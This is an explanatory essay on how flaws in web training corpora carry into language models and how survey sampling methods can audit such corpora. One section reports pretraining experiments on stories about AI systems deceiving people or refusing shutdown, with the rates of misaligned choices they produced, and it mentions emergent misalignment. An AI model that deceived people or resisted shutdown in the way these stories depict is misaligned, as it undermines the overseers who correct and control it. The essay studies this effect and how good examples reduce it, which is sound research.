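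Different corpora also lack the same facts. Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for each question in five corpora, including C4, the Pile and Wikipedia, and the rank correlations between the counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. Adding one corpus to another therefore does little to improve coverage of rare facts. The high correlations also make a public corpus a reasonable substitute for an undisclosed one. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models this way, but cautions that such counts show associations and not what a particular model was trained on.

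Researchers can avoid this problem by using models with published corpora. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, tested OLMo 2, an open family of models, on people, places and other subjects that its corpus mentions often or exactly once. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25 percent:

| Parameters | Subjects mentioned often | Subjects mentioned once |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 86.5% | 53.6% |
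| 13 billion | 87.7% | 60.9% |
| 32 billion | 92.2% | 68.2% |

Larger models narrow the gap from 33 points to 24. Multiple-choice questions can give their answers away, so these scores don't show that one mention teaches a model half of what it needs. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest of four options scored 46 percent on a widely used biology test. The count of one mention is also too low, because Ye and colleagues searched for exact names and missed nicknames and phrases such as "the team".

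Some of the gap comes from prompting rather than the corpus. When Ye and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, the smallest model's score on subjects mentioned once rose from 53.6 to 63.3 percent, without any further training. The largest model's score barely changed. A researcher who tested the smallest model without examples would have wrongly attributed those roughly 10 points to the corpus.

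Ye and colleagues also asked about events after the models' release, which the corpus couldn't contain. The models scored between 33 and 44 percent on these questions, compared with 70 to 83 percent on subjects in the corpus. But Ye and colleagues had first discarded every question that any of the three models answered correctly even once in 11 attempts, so the low scores are partly a result of this selection. A gap remains without it, though its size varies.

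*LMEnt*, which tracks indirect mentions as well as names, describes 12 small models trained only on Wikipedia. They reached 66 percent on questions whose subject and answer often appear together, but 7.4 percent on the whole test. OLMo-1B, an older open model trained on far more text, also scored 66 percent on the frequent pairs and 10.4 percent overall. During training, the small models learned frequent facts more readily than rare ones but also forgot them more often, so copies of the same model saved at different times can differ on a fact that the corpus repeats many times.

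A model can give a wrong answer even when its training corpus contains the fact. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) describes a system that looks up a relevant document in a model's own pretraining data and adds it to the prompt. Accuracy rose substantially on questions with only a few related documents. The text for those questions had survived the crawler and the filters, so the errors arose in learning or recall.

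### Deciding by lot what a corpus repeats

Famous facts differ from obscure ones in many ways besides frequency. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) removed those differences by randomly choosing whether each book passage, biography or test question would appear in the corpus 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The researchers trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. All the inserted text made up 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus.

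The models memorised a text more when the corpus contained more copies of it, and the larger models needed fewer copies to memorise it. The same number of copies led to less memorisation in the larger corpus, so a text's share of the corpus matters as well as the number of copies. These results are direct evidence that duplicates left in a corpus change the model.

The order of the text mattered too. Models given the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training had lost them by the end, while models given them only in the last quarter memorised more than models given them throughout. The order in which questionnaires are entered does not affect a survey mean, but two developers who train on the same corpus in different orders can get models that have memorised different texts.

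Memorising a text is also different from learning what it teaches. Training on a single copy of a test question raised accuracy on that question in some tests, but mostly did not help the models with other questions of the same kind. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a sentence refers to, they did worse on memorised questions in a new format than on questions they had never seen. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on many different wordings of a biography was better at producing personal details from a name alone than one trained on many identical copies. Deduplication misses most reworded copies, which may help models learn.

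### Changing one decision about the corpus

Random insertion shows how a model treats individual texts. To measure the effect of a corpus builder's decision, researchers train otherwise identical models on corpora that differ only in that decision. Fan and colleagues did this for the decision whether to include text from sites that refuse crawlers.

In an early large study of this question, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters. For one set of models, they rebuilt C4 from Common Crawl releases of different years. Models did worse on tests that were older or newer than their corpus. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the test task, didn't make up the difference, and the effect was stronger in these models than in ones with 20 million parameters. In survey terms, an old corpus resembles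 an old list of addresses, and these results show that the resulting error reaches the model.

Longpre and colleagues' filtering experiments had mixed results. Removing pages that a classifier scored as low quality improved performance on question answering, even though less text remained, but the models also produced more toxic text. Removing toxic pages made the models produce less toxic text but perform worse on question answering. The researchers couldn't predict these effects from the characteristics of the text removed. Books, for instance, had both high quality scores and high toxicity scores. Auditing what a filter deletes is therefore an unreliable way to predict how the model will change.

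O'Brien and colleagues wanted open models that lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons, so they removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which made up 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training stage. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens with and without this filter. On questions about the hazardous material, the filtered model did no better than chance when it had to score each answer separately. Tests of other knowledge showed no apparent overall loss.

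The filtered models' gap in knowledge persisted even after O'Brien and colleagues trained them on about 300 million more tokens of text on the deleted subject. Yet the same models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so filtering had removed the facts without removing the ability to read about them. The researchers didn't turn these models into chatbots, so the experiment can't show how conversational post-training would have changed the result.

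O'Brien and colleagues also used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite biology papers to make them wrong, then mixed the results into the last stage of training. This barely reduced the models' scores beyond what filtering had achieved, and often raised them. One explanation they offer is that the rewritten text still taught the models enough about biology to exploit shortcuts in the tests. Another is that errors made separately in each document don't add up to a coherent false belief. If so, scattered mistakes in a corpus act more like noise in survey answers than like a bias, and a falsehood repeated in the same form across thousands of pages would be more dangerous, though the experiment didn't test that.

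### Stories about AI

Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. A model trained on them might learn to expect AI assistants to behave this way, and then do so itself. Developers call such unwanted behaviour misalignment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed in their text about AI. One had ordinary web text, and one had text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. The other two had ordinary text plus about 1 percent of generated documents, in which AI systems either misbehaved or behaved well. The researchers then gave the models scenarios with one acceptable action and one misaligned action. Some of these scenarios matched the added documents and others did not:

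| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, matching scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to scenarios that no document covered. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model choosing at random between two options would pick the misaligned one half of the time, so the rise from 45 to 51 percent could mean that the model's preference weakened, not that it learned a bad one. The bad examples also had no effect on scenarios that no document covered. Each model comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences are somewhat uncertain.

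Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples still made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model, 9 percent compared with 34 percent in the matching scenarios. The harm from the bad examples did not last through post-training, and the model with those examples now did better than the ordinary one.

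Timing also mattered here. Adding the good examples only in the last 1 percent of training used about a tenth as much added text as adding them throughout, but the rates after post-training without that instruction were close, at 15.2 percent and 13.2 percent respectively.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a test on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. Researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good examples, trained another on as many tokens of the bad ones, and gave a third neither. All three copies then received training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, but no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, with smaller differences. On more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad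 examples did not differ consistently, and both did at least as well as the third. On tasks where the model acts on its own, the three copies had about the same average scores.

OpenAI used a different model, less of the added text and much more reasoning training, so the comparison can't show which of these differences weakened the effect. Text about AI in the training corpus clearly can change how a model answers similar questions, but it is still a conjecture that such text changes what a modern model does when it is used for work.

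The pretraining mix might also matter indirectly, by changing how a model responds to later training. *Emergent misalignment* is the tendency of a model to misbehave broadly after training on a narrow kind of bad example. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that, in an artificial dataset, more exposure to misaligned responses in pretraining roughly doubled emergent misalignment on the hardest task, from 7 to 15 percent, but made little difference on the easiest.

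### Training on text that models wrote

As AI text spreads on the web, new models learn partly from the output of older ones, so one model's errors can enter the next model's corpus.

Even if every model learned its corpus perfectly, training each one on the previous model's output would lose some kinds of text through sampling error alone. Suppose a model reads 1,000 documents, learns the exact share of each kind and writes 1,000 new documents by drawing kinds at random in those shares. The next model reads only the new documents and does the same. If a kind of text had a single document in the original corpus, the chance that it's absent from the first generated corpus is (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 37 percent. Once absent, it can't come back, and the chance that it has disappeared rises to about 84 percent after ten rounds. Researchers call this progressive loss, which affects rare kinds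 of text first, *model collapse*.

The usual reply is that nobody has to throw the old text away. Suppose each model's 1,000 documents join the corpus instead of replacing it. The first batch then makes up half of the corpus, so its sampling error counts for half and its variance for a quarter. The next batch makes up a third, and its variance counts for a ninth. If p is the original share of some kind of text and N the number of documents in a batch, then however many rounds follow:

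variance ≤ (1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ...) × p(1 − p)/N ≈ 0.64 × p(1 − p)/N

Suppose a kind of text starts at 10 percent of the corpus. If new batches accumulate alongside the original documents, the standard deviation of that text's share never exceeds 0.8 percentage points, and no kind of text can vanish. If each batch replaces the last, the standard deviation reaches about 9 points after 100 rounds.

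Keeping the old text limits this random drift, but it doesn't remove bias. Suppose informal writing starts at 10 percent of the corpus and each model produces it at 80 percent of the rate in its training data. If each new batch replaces the last, informal writing falls to 1.1 percent after ten rounds. If the batches accumulate, it falls to 6.6 percent and keeps falling, but more slowly. The real web is between the two cases, since old pages disappear while new ones arrive. Builders who still use old crawls are closer to accumulation than those who take only the latest release.

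Developers also generate training text deliberately, and this text can help. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) describes training the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on blogs, forum posts and textbooks generated by various models. OLMo 2's accuracy on factual questions did not depend noticeably on the size of the generating model (correlation −0.11) or on how much that model already knew about the subject (−0.18), but it rose with the amount of text generated (0.68). These correlations are imprecise because each is based on at most 11 cases.

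Tice and colleagues' stories about AI were also AI-generated, and about 1 percent of such text in the training data was enough to change their models' answers. Both experiments used a single round of text commissioned for a purpose, so they are poor evidence about a web that fills with uncommissioned AI text over many years.

### Asking models survey questions

If a corpus contains too much writing by some groups, a model might take on their opinions. A direct way to check is to give the model an opinion poll. Santurkar and colleagues introduced the standard method in 2023. They showed the model a question with lettered answers, recorded the probability it gave each letter, and compared these probabilities with the answers of different groups of Americans. Some researchers then suggested that the groups a model resembled most were better represented in its training data.

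In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) objected that the models might not be answering the questions at all. They put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, to 43 models with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters. Americans divide almost evenly between men and women, but few have given birth in the past year, so the true answers are much more lopsided on some questions than on others. Any one model's answers were about equally lopsided whatever the question.

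The letters explained much of this. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated each question with the answers in different orders and measured how often a model chose "A":

A-bias = share of choices labelled A − 1 / number of answers

A model whose answers didn't depend on the letters would have a bias score of zero, but every model showed a substantial bias. People also favour early answers in surveys, but the models favoured the letter A even when it wasn't listed first. Averaging over the answer orders cancels this bias, and most models' answers were then close to random.

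Random answers can look like a group's opinions. Suppose 52 percent of one group and 80 percent of another agree with a statement. A model that answers at random agrees half the time, which is 2 points from the first group and 30 from the second. A researcher might conclude that the corpus over-represents the first group, although the model would have given the same answers after training on any corpus. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in other surveys that earlier studies had used. The exception was among models with more than 70 billion parameters, whose answers moved closer to the census figures after the models were trained to follow instructions.

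Newer models do better on averages, but not on the differences between groups. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) gave models profiles of people from several countries, including their age, sex, education and work, and asked the models to answer questions on happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust as those people would. They compared the answers for more than 600 groups with the World Values Survey, scoring separately how close the model came to each group and whether the right groups differed from each other.

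Across 164 combinations of model (including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra), question and method, the median score was 0.83 out of 1 for closeness and 0.06 for the pattern of differences. A model can get such scores if its answers differ between women and men where the survey shows agreement, and match between young and old people where the survey shows a difference. Training on survey answers from Mexico brought models closer to the Mexican average but did not help them reproduce the differences among Mexicans.

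da Silva and colleagues build on a 2025 study by Boelaert and colleagues, who found that models favour different groups from one question to the next, and that the groups also change from model to model. This counts against the simple idea that a model speaks for whoever wrote most of its corpus. Models share a good deal of web text, so one would expect them to lean towards the same groups. But their post-training differs, and it could hide a common tendency.

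*Who Counts?* (von der Heyde, 2025) concludes that language models can't fully replace human respondents in survey research, though they could support surveys if people supervise and check them. A model's answers to a poll are also poor evidence about who wrote its training text, because the same answers can come from post-training or from the order of the answer options.

### Which corpus errors cause model errors?

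The evidence is strongest where researchers changed a corpus and trained on the result:

| Error in the corpus | Evidence | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Few or no documents on a subject | Matched runs by Kandpal and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues | Shown: it loses facts |
| Outdated text | Matched runs by Longpre and colleagues | Shown: it does worse on tests from other periods |
| Leftover copies | Random insertion by Wei and colleagues | Shown: it memorises the text |
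| Tables lost in extraction | Matched runs with three extractors | Shown: it answers fewer questions about tables |
| One-sided text about AI | Matched runs by Tice and colleagues and OpenAI | Shown on similar questions, but not on realistic tasks |
| Scattered false statements | Rewritten biology papers | No clear effect in the one experiment |
| Too little text in a dialect, or from people with some opinion | Audits of filters and polls of models | Inferred |
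| AI text spreading on the web | Calculations and single-round experiments | Inferred |

Most of the changes in these experiments were deliberate and concentrated, such as deleting a whole subject. Ordinary corpus errors are often more spread out, and their effects can be too small for the usual tests to detect, as with the 8 percent of tokens from sites that refuse crawlers.

The effect of the crawler's choice of pages is the hardest to test. This choice affected the trained models in the Craw4LLM simulation, but the simulation covered only pages that a crawler had already fetched. To measure the full effect, researchers would have to train a second model on a random sample of the web, and nobody has such a sample.

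## How can a corpus be audited with survey methods?

Common Crawl publishes an index of the pages it fetched in each crawl, whereas the web has no such list. Researchers can therefore sample pages from a crawl with known inclusion probabilities, although the results hold only for that crawl.

### The index as a sampling frame

Common Crawl's *URL Index* describes a table of addresses and archive files, in a format suited to bulk queries. Older papers call the table the columnar index, its name until June 2026. Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, reports that the index for one crawl takes up less than 200 gigabytes, compared with about 75 terabytes for the crawl itself. An entry gives the server's response code, the file type, up to three languages and the page's position in the archive. Researchers can therefore choose pages from the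 index and download only those.

This frame has some overcoverage, but it is easy to remove. Of the 4.09 billion entries for one crawl from autumn 2023, about 16 percent record robots.txt files, redirects or failed requests. The index identifies these entries, whereas a survey institute with a list of telephone numbers often has to call a number to find out that it belongs to a shop rather than a household.

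The simplest design gives every page the same chance of being selected. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Pew Research Center drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026 and ran an AI-text detector on them. Such a sample needs no weights but contains few pages from small groups such as the best-connected domains.

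### A survey of 71 crawls

Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 domains to estimate how many pages contain text that AI wrote or edited. The sample covered every crawl from January 2019 to August 2026.

For each crawl, they ranked the domains by PageRank and cut the ranking into six tiers, from the top 0.001 percent to the bottom 90 percent. They drew 20,000 domains, including the whole top tier, and then drew pages at random within each domain. A page's chance of selection is the product of two fractions:

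inclusion probability = (domains drawn / domains in the tier) × (pages drawn / pages on the domain)

Suppose auditors randomly draw 5,000 of a tier's 1 million domains, then 10 of the 200 pages on one of those domains. Each of the ten pages had a 0.005 × 0.05 = 0.00025 chance of being selected, so it represents 4,000 pages in the tier.

They then used poststratification to restore the crawl's proportions. They divided the pages into cells by tier, language, length and type of domain (such as .com or .gov), estimated the share of AI text in each cell, and weighted each cell by its number of pages. They counted the pages in the three most central tiers and estimated the number in each of the other tiers from a separate sample.

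The estimates for August 2026 cover only eligible pages, those with at least 500 characters of main text:

| Eligible pages | Share with AI text |
|---|---|
| All | 23.6% |
| Most central tier | 11.6% |
| Least central tier | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com domains | 29.5% |
| .gov domains | 5.8% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
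| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

If every tier had the same mix of page languages, lengths and domain types, the shares would still range from 11.1 to 26.7 percent, so the mix of pages doesn't explain the difference between tiers. The overall share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

Common Crawl favours well-connected sites, where AI text is rarer. If this pattern also holds among the pages it doesn't fetch, selection error makes the share of AI text smaller in the crawl than on the web.

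The estimated share of AI text also depends on whether pages are weighted equally or by PageRank, a rough measure of how often someone who follows links at random would land on a page. Averaged over all the crawls, the most central tier holds 4.2 percent of eligible pages but 30.2 percent of the PageRank. Weighting by PageRank would estimate how much AI text such a reader meets, and would give a lower figure.

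### Correcting for a faulty detector

A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI pages that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human pages that it correctly leaves unflagged. If p is the true share of AI pages, then:

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives a correction that statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

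Suppose a detector of AI text has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, and it flags 8 percent of pages. The true share of pages with AI text is (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.85 − 0.05), or 3.75 percent. Out of 10,000 pages, 375 contain AI text and the detector flags 319 of them. It also flags 481 of the 9,625 human pages, so most of its 800 flags are wrong.

When AI text is rare, the result depends heavily on specificity. With the same 8 percent flagged, a specificity of 0.97 would give a true share of 6.1 percent, and one of 0.93 would give 1.3 percent.

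Specificity can also differ between the groups a researcher wants to compare. Among pages from before 2022, Visokay and colleagues' main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5 percent of those only in English but 28.5 percent of those in English and another language. Since these pages predate ChatGPT, the raw flags would overstate the amount of AI text, especially on bilingual pages.

The old crawls also make the correction possible. Visokay and colleagues assumed that the 30 crawls from 2019 to 2021 contained almost no AI text, so nearly every flag was a mistake. From those flags they estimated Open Pangram's specificity on the same kinds of page they wanted to study. They checked the assumption with a newer commercial detector from the same company, which flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages. Neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

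Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a set of crawled pages known to contain AI text, so Visokay and colleagues used collections of labelled texts. Open Pangram detected 72 percent of the AI texts in a large English collection, but only 36 percent in a collection covering eight other languages. Those texts came from models of about 2023, and more than half of the non-English pages in the crawl sample are in languages that none of the collections cover.

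They put these error rates into a statistical model that corrects every cell and carries the uncertainty into the results. The 95 percent interval for August 2026 runs from 22.9 to 24.4 percent, but it assumes that the detector's accuracy changed only once, after 2021. A model with no change gives an estimate of 27.7 percent but fits the data much worse. In a pilot on part of the data, they let the specificity drift gradually, and the final estimate fell to between 9 and 22 percent. The pilot data could not distinguish between a single change and a gradual one. A rise in flags can come from more AI text or from more false alarms, and telling them apart would require recent pages of known authorship. The published interval is therefore too narrow to reflect the real uncertainty.

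The model also leaves out the similarity between pages on the same domain, because including it would have required too much computation. Each crawl contributed about 72,000 pages from 20,000 domains, or 3.6 pages per domain. If half of the variation lay between domains, as Ostendorff found for quality scores, the design effect would be 2.3 and the sampling error would be about 1.5 times as large as if the pages were independent. Visokay and colleagues expect the omission to have little effect on their group estimates.

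They also acknowledge limits on coverage. The study leaves out pages that the crawler can't reach, including much of social media, and most single posts and reviews, because they are shorter than the minimum length. A long comment thread counts as one page however many people wrote it.

Pew Research Center's figure is much lower, at 10 percent of English-language pages according to Visokay and colleagues. Pew reported the uncorrected share that the detector flagged, and the two studies also counted different pages. Visokay and colleagues calculate that Open Pangram would flag 13 to 19 percent of all English-language captures. That is closer to Pew's figure but still higher, so part of the gap remains unexplained.

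### Auditing part of a crawl

Common Crawl divides each crawl into 100 segments, so analyzing one segment takes about 1 percent of the work of analyzing the whole crawl. Thompson looked for the segments that most resemble the whole. For four crawls from 2019 to 2023, he ranked file types by how common they were in each segment and in the full crawl. The correlations between the segment rankings and the full-crawl rankings ranged from 0.853 to 0.965.

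Some kinds of page are unevenly spread across the segments, although the segments are supposed to be random subsets. One file type occurs 37,414 times in the 2019 crawl, an average of about 374 per segment, but three neighbouring segments contained 354, none and 2. Files of this type probably come from a few sites whose pages the crawler stored together. For such pages, an estimate from one segment therefore has a design effect, meaning that its variance is larger than it would be with a simple random sample of the same size.

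Choosing the best-matching segment resembles the balanced sampling that statisticians used before Neyman. It guarantees a good match only on the property used to choose the segment. In Thompson's test on the 2019 crawl, the five segments that matched best on file type scored 57.7 for their match on language, compared with 54.6 for the average segment. Several segments drawn at random would match less closely on file type, but the differences between them would show how large the error is.

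Thompson used two well-matched segments to study the dates that servers give for when a page last changed. About 17 percent of pages had such a date, and a survey methodologist would call the missing dates item nonresponse. Among dated pages from the two days when the crawler collected these segments, 53 percent had the exact second of the crawler's request as their date. The server had composed these pages on the spot, so their dates don't measure the age of the text.

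*Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) uses samples to look for spam. Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained a tokenizer, a program that finds frequently repeated strings, on a small part of each corpus. They then had a language model use web search results to sort the strings into ordinary text and "pollution", mainly pornography and gambling. In the Chinese parts of 11 open corpora, the polluted share ranged from 0.50 percent in WuDao to 83.4 percent in OSCAR, with mC4 at 25.4 percent. In Common Crawl's Chinese text, the share rose from 38.0 percent in 2025 to 79.5 percent in 2026.

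Zhang, Tang and colleagues counted strings of at least three Chinese characters, not pages, so their figures leave out the many ordinary Chinese words that have one or two. Advertisements repeat long phrases, so this measure gives them extra weight. The comparison over time uses a single crawl per year, so the jump in 2026 may reflect a spam network that trapped the crawler as much as a change in the Chinese web.

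They also read the beginning of each corpus instead of drawing pages at random. On Common Crawl, reading the beginning was 22 times as fast and about as accurate. The method could give badly wrong results in a corpus sorted by site or date, where the first pages differ from the rest.

The results for the cleanest corpora need the same correction as the AI detector's results. The classifier mislabelled 2.7 percent of test strings. Changing labels at random at that rate moved the estimates for Common Crawl by at most 1.6 points, which is small compared with the total of 79.5 percent. But if only 0.50 percent of a corpus is labelled as polluted, a classifier with 99.5 percent specificity would produce the same figure from perfectly clean text. The audit therefore shows large differences between corpora, but not that the cleanest ones still contain spam.

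### Popular sites give a different answer

Auditors often look only at well-known sites to save work. *You Get What You Sample* (Zhang, Yang and Pellegrino, 2026) reviewed 107 security papers that sampled websites and found that 87 used the top of a popularity list. It then compared Tranco, a ranking of popular domains, with 24.8 million hosts from Common Crawl's October 2025 release.

In Common Crawl, 54.7 percent of hosts had at least one faulty security setting among the types that could be checked. In random samples from Tranco's top 500,000 domains, the share was about 38 percent, and larger samples did not bring it closer to the Common Crawl figure. No single factor would correct the difference, because its direction depends on the type of fault. Faulty declarations of file type affected 16.4 percent of Common Crawl hosts and 0.4 percent of Tranco domains, while weak protection against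 injected code affected 14.7 percent of Common Crawl hosts and 24.0 percent of Tranco domains.

Some of the gap may come from the method. Zhang, Yang and Pellegrino visited up to 250 pages on each popular domain with a browser, but used stored responses for Common Crawl. They counted a domain as faulty if any of its pages was, so checking more pages makes a domain more likely to count as faulty. They also measured security settings, not text. Still, Longpre and colleagues found a similar contrast between the robots.txt rules of large and random domains, so an audit of a corpus's biggest sites is poor evidence about the rest.

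Zhang, Yang and Pellegrino suggest that auditors who don't know how common a problem is start with a random 2 percent sample and double it until the estimate and its margin of error settle. In 1,000 trials for each of three faults on the Common Crawl hosts, the doubling typically stopped at 4 percent. At least 99 percent of the estimates were within 5 percent of the full count.

### An error profile for a corpus

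In 1978 the US government published an "error profile" of the survey behind its employment figures, which went through the survey operation by operation and set out the possible errors in each. A corpus builder could do the same:

| Entry | What the builder reports | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Population, unit and date, such as public Portuguese pages in 2026 | The builder's decision |
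| Known exclusions | Logins, refusals, languages left out | Crawler logs and opt-out lists |
| Losses | Pages, hosts and tokens left after each step, by language | Counts from the pipeline |
| Mistakes | Eligible pages removed and ineligible pages kept | People who judge random samples of both |
| Effects of choices | Results with other extractors, classifiers and thresholds | Replicate pipelines |
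| Weights | Each page's chance of being kept, and any repetition | The pipeline's settings |

Corpus builders already publish parts of such an audit. Li and colleagues reported how many documents remained after each step in building CuraWeb, but removing a document is not necessarily an error. Zhang, Tang and colleagues found 0.50 percent polluted strings in the cleaner version of ChineseWebText, another Chinese corpus, and 2.35 percent in the full version. This suggests that its quality filter removes spam, but doesn't show how much ordinary Chinese text the filter also removes.

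To estimate how many eligible pages were lost, the builder has to save a random sample of what each step discards. Suppose a filter cuts 50 million Portuguese pages to 20 million. People judge 1,000 of the removed pages and find that 120 were eligible, so the filter wrongly removed about 12 percent of 30 million, or 3.6 million pages. The margin of error is 2 percentage points, or 0.6 million pages. If they also judge 1,000 kept pages and find that 50 are ineligible, the corpus contains about 19 million of the 22.6 million eligible pages, so the filter kept about 84 percent of what it should have. This takes 2,000 judgements, however large the corpus is.

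Running replicate pipelines on the same pages measures how much the results depend on the builder's choices. Mahalanobis's experiments with interviewers were similar, except that every pipeline can process the same pages. Suppose three extractors run on the same 100,000 random pages and find a usable table on 2, 3 and 7 percent of them. The mean is 4 percent and the standard deviation between extractors is 2.6 points, while the sampling error is only 0.06 points. Testing more pages would reduce only the sampling error, so the money would be better spent on paying people to check some of these pages, including ones on which the extractors agree.

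### What builders have to disclose

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a widely used proposal for documenting training data, comes close to such a profile. It has builders explain whether their data are a sample from a larger set, how they drew the sample and how they checked that it was representative. But builders can answer in general terms, for example by writing that they filtered for quality without giving the number of pages removed or the share removed by mistake.

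Legal rules require less detail about errors. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's 2025 template, providers name their crawlers, give the crawl dates and list the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of content taken, with a shorter list for small companies. A California law, AB 2013, has required developers since January 2026 to post a high-level summary, including the approximate number of data points and whether they cleaned the data. Neither the EU nor California requires developers to report a target population, losses at each step or tests of what the filters removed.

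A list of the largest domains is a poor basis for an audit, though it helps publishers find out whether a company used their work. In Visokay and colleagues' study, AI text was most common in the least central tier, which contains 90 percent of domains. Many of these domains are small business or personal sites with too few pages to appear on such a list.

If a company keeps its corpus closed, outsiders have no index to sample from. They can't calculate inclusion probabilities, count the pages lost or run another pipeline on the same pages. They can audit Common Crawl, but they don't know which crawls the company used or what it removed. They can also test the finished model, but its answers reflect post-training as well as the corpus.

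A company could allow an audit without publishing its corpus. Statistical agencies let approved researchers work with confidential records in secure facilities, and an auditor could sample a corpus in the same way. With a random sample of 1,000 documents, the auditor could estimate the share of documents with any given characteristic to within about 3 percentage points. The auditor would have to control the random draw, because if the company picked the sample, each document's chance of selection would be unknown. The company would also have to keep a sample of the pages it discarded, or the auditor could check only the text it kept.
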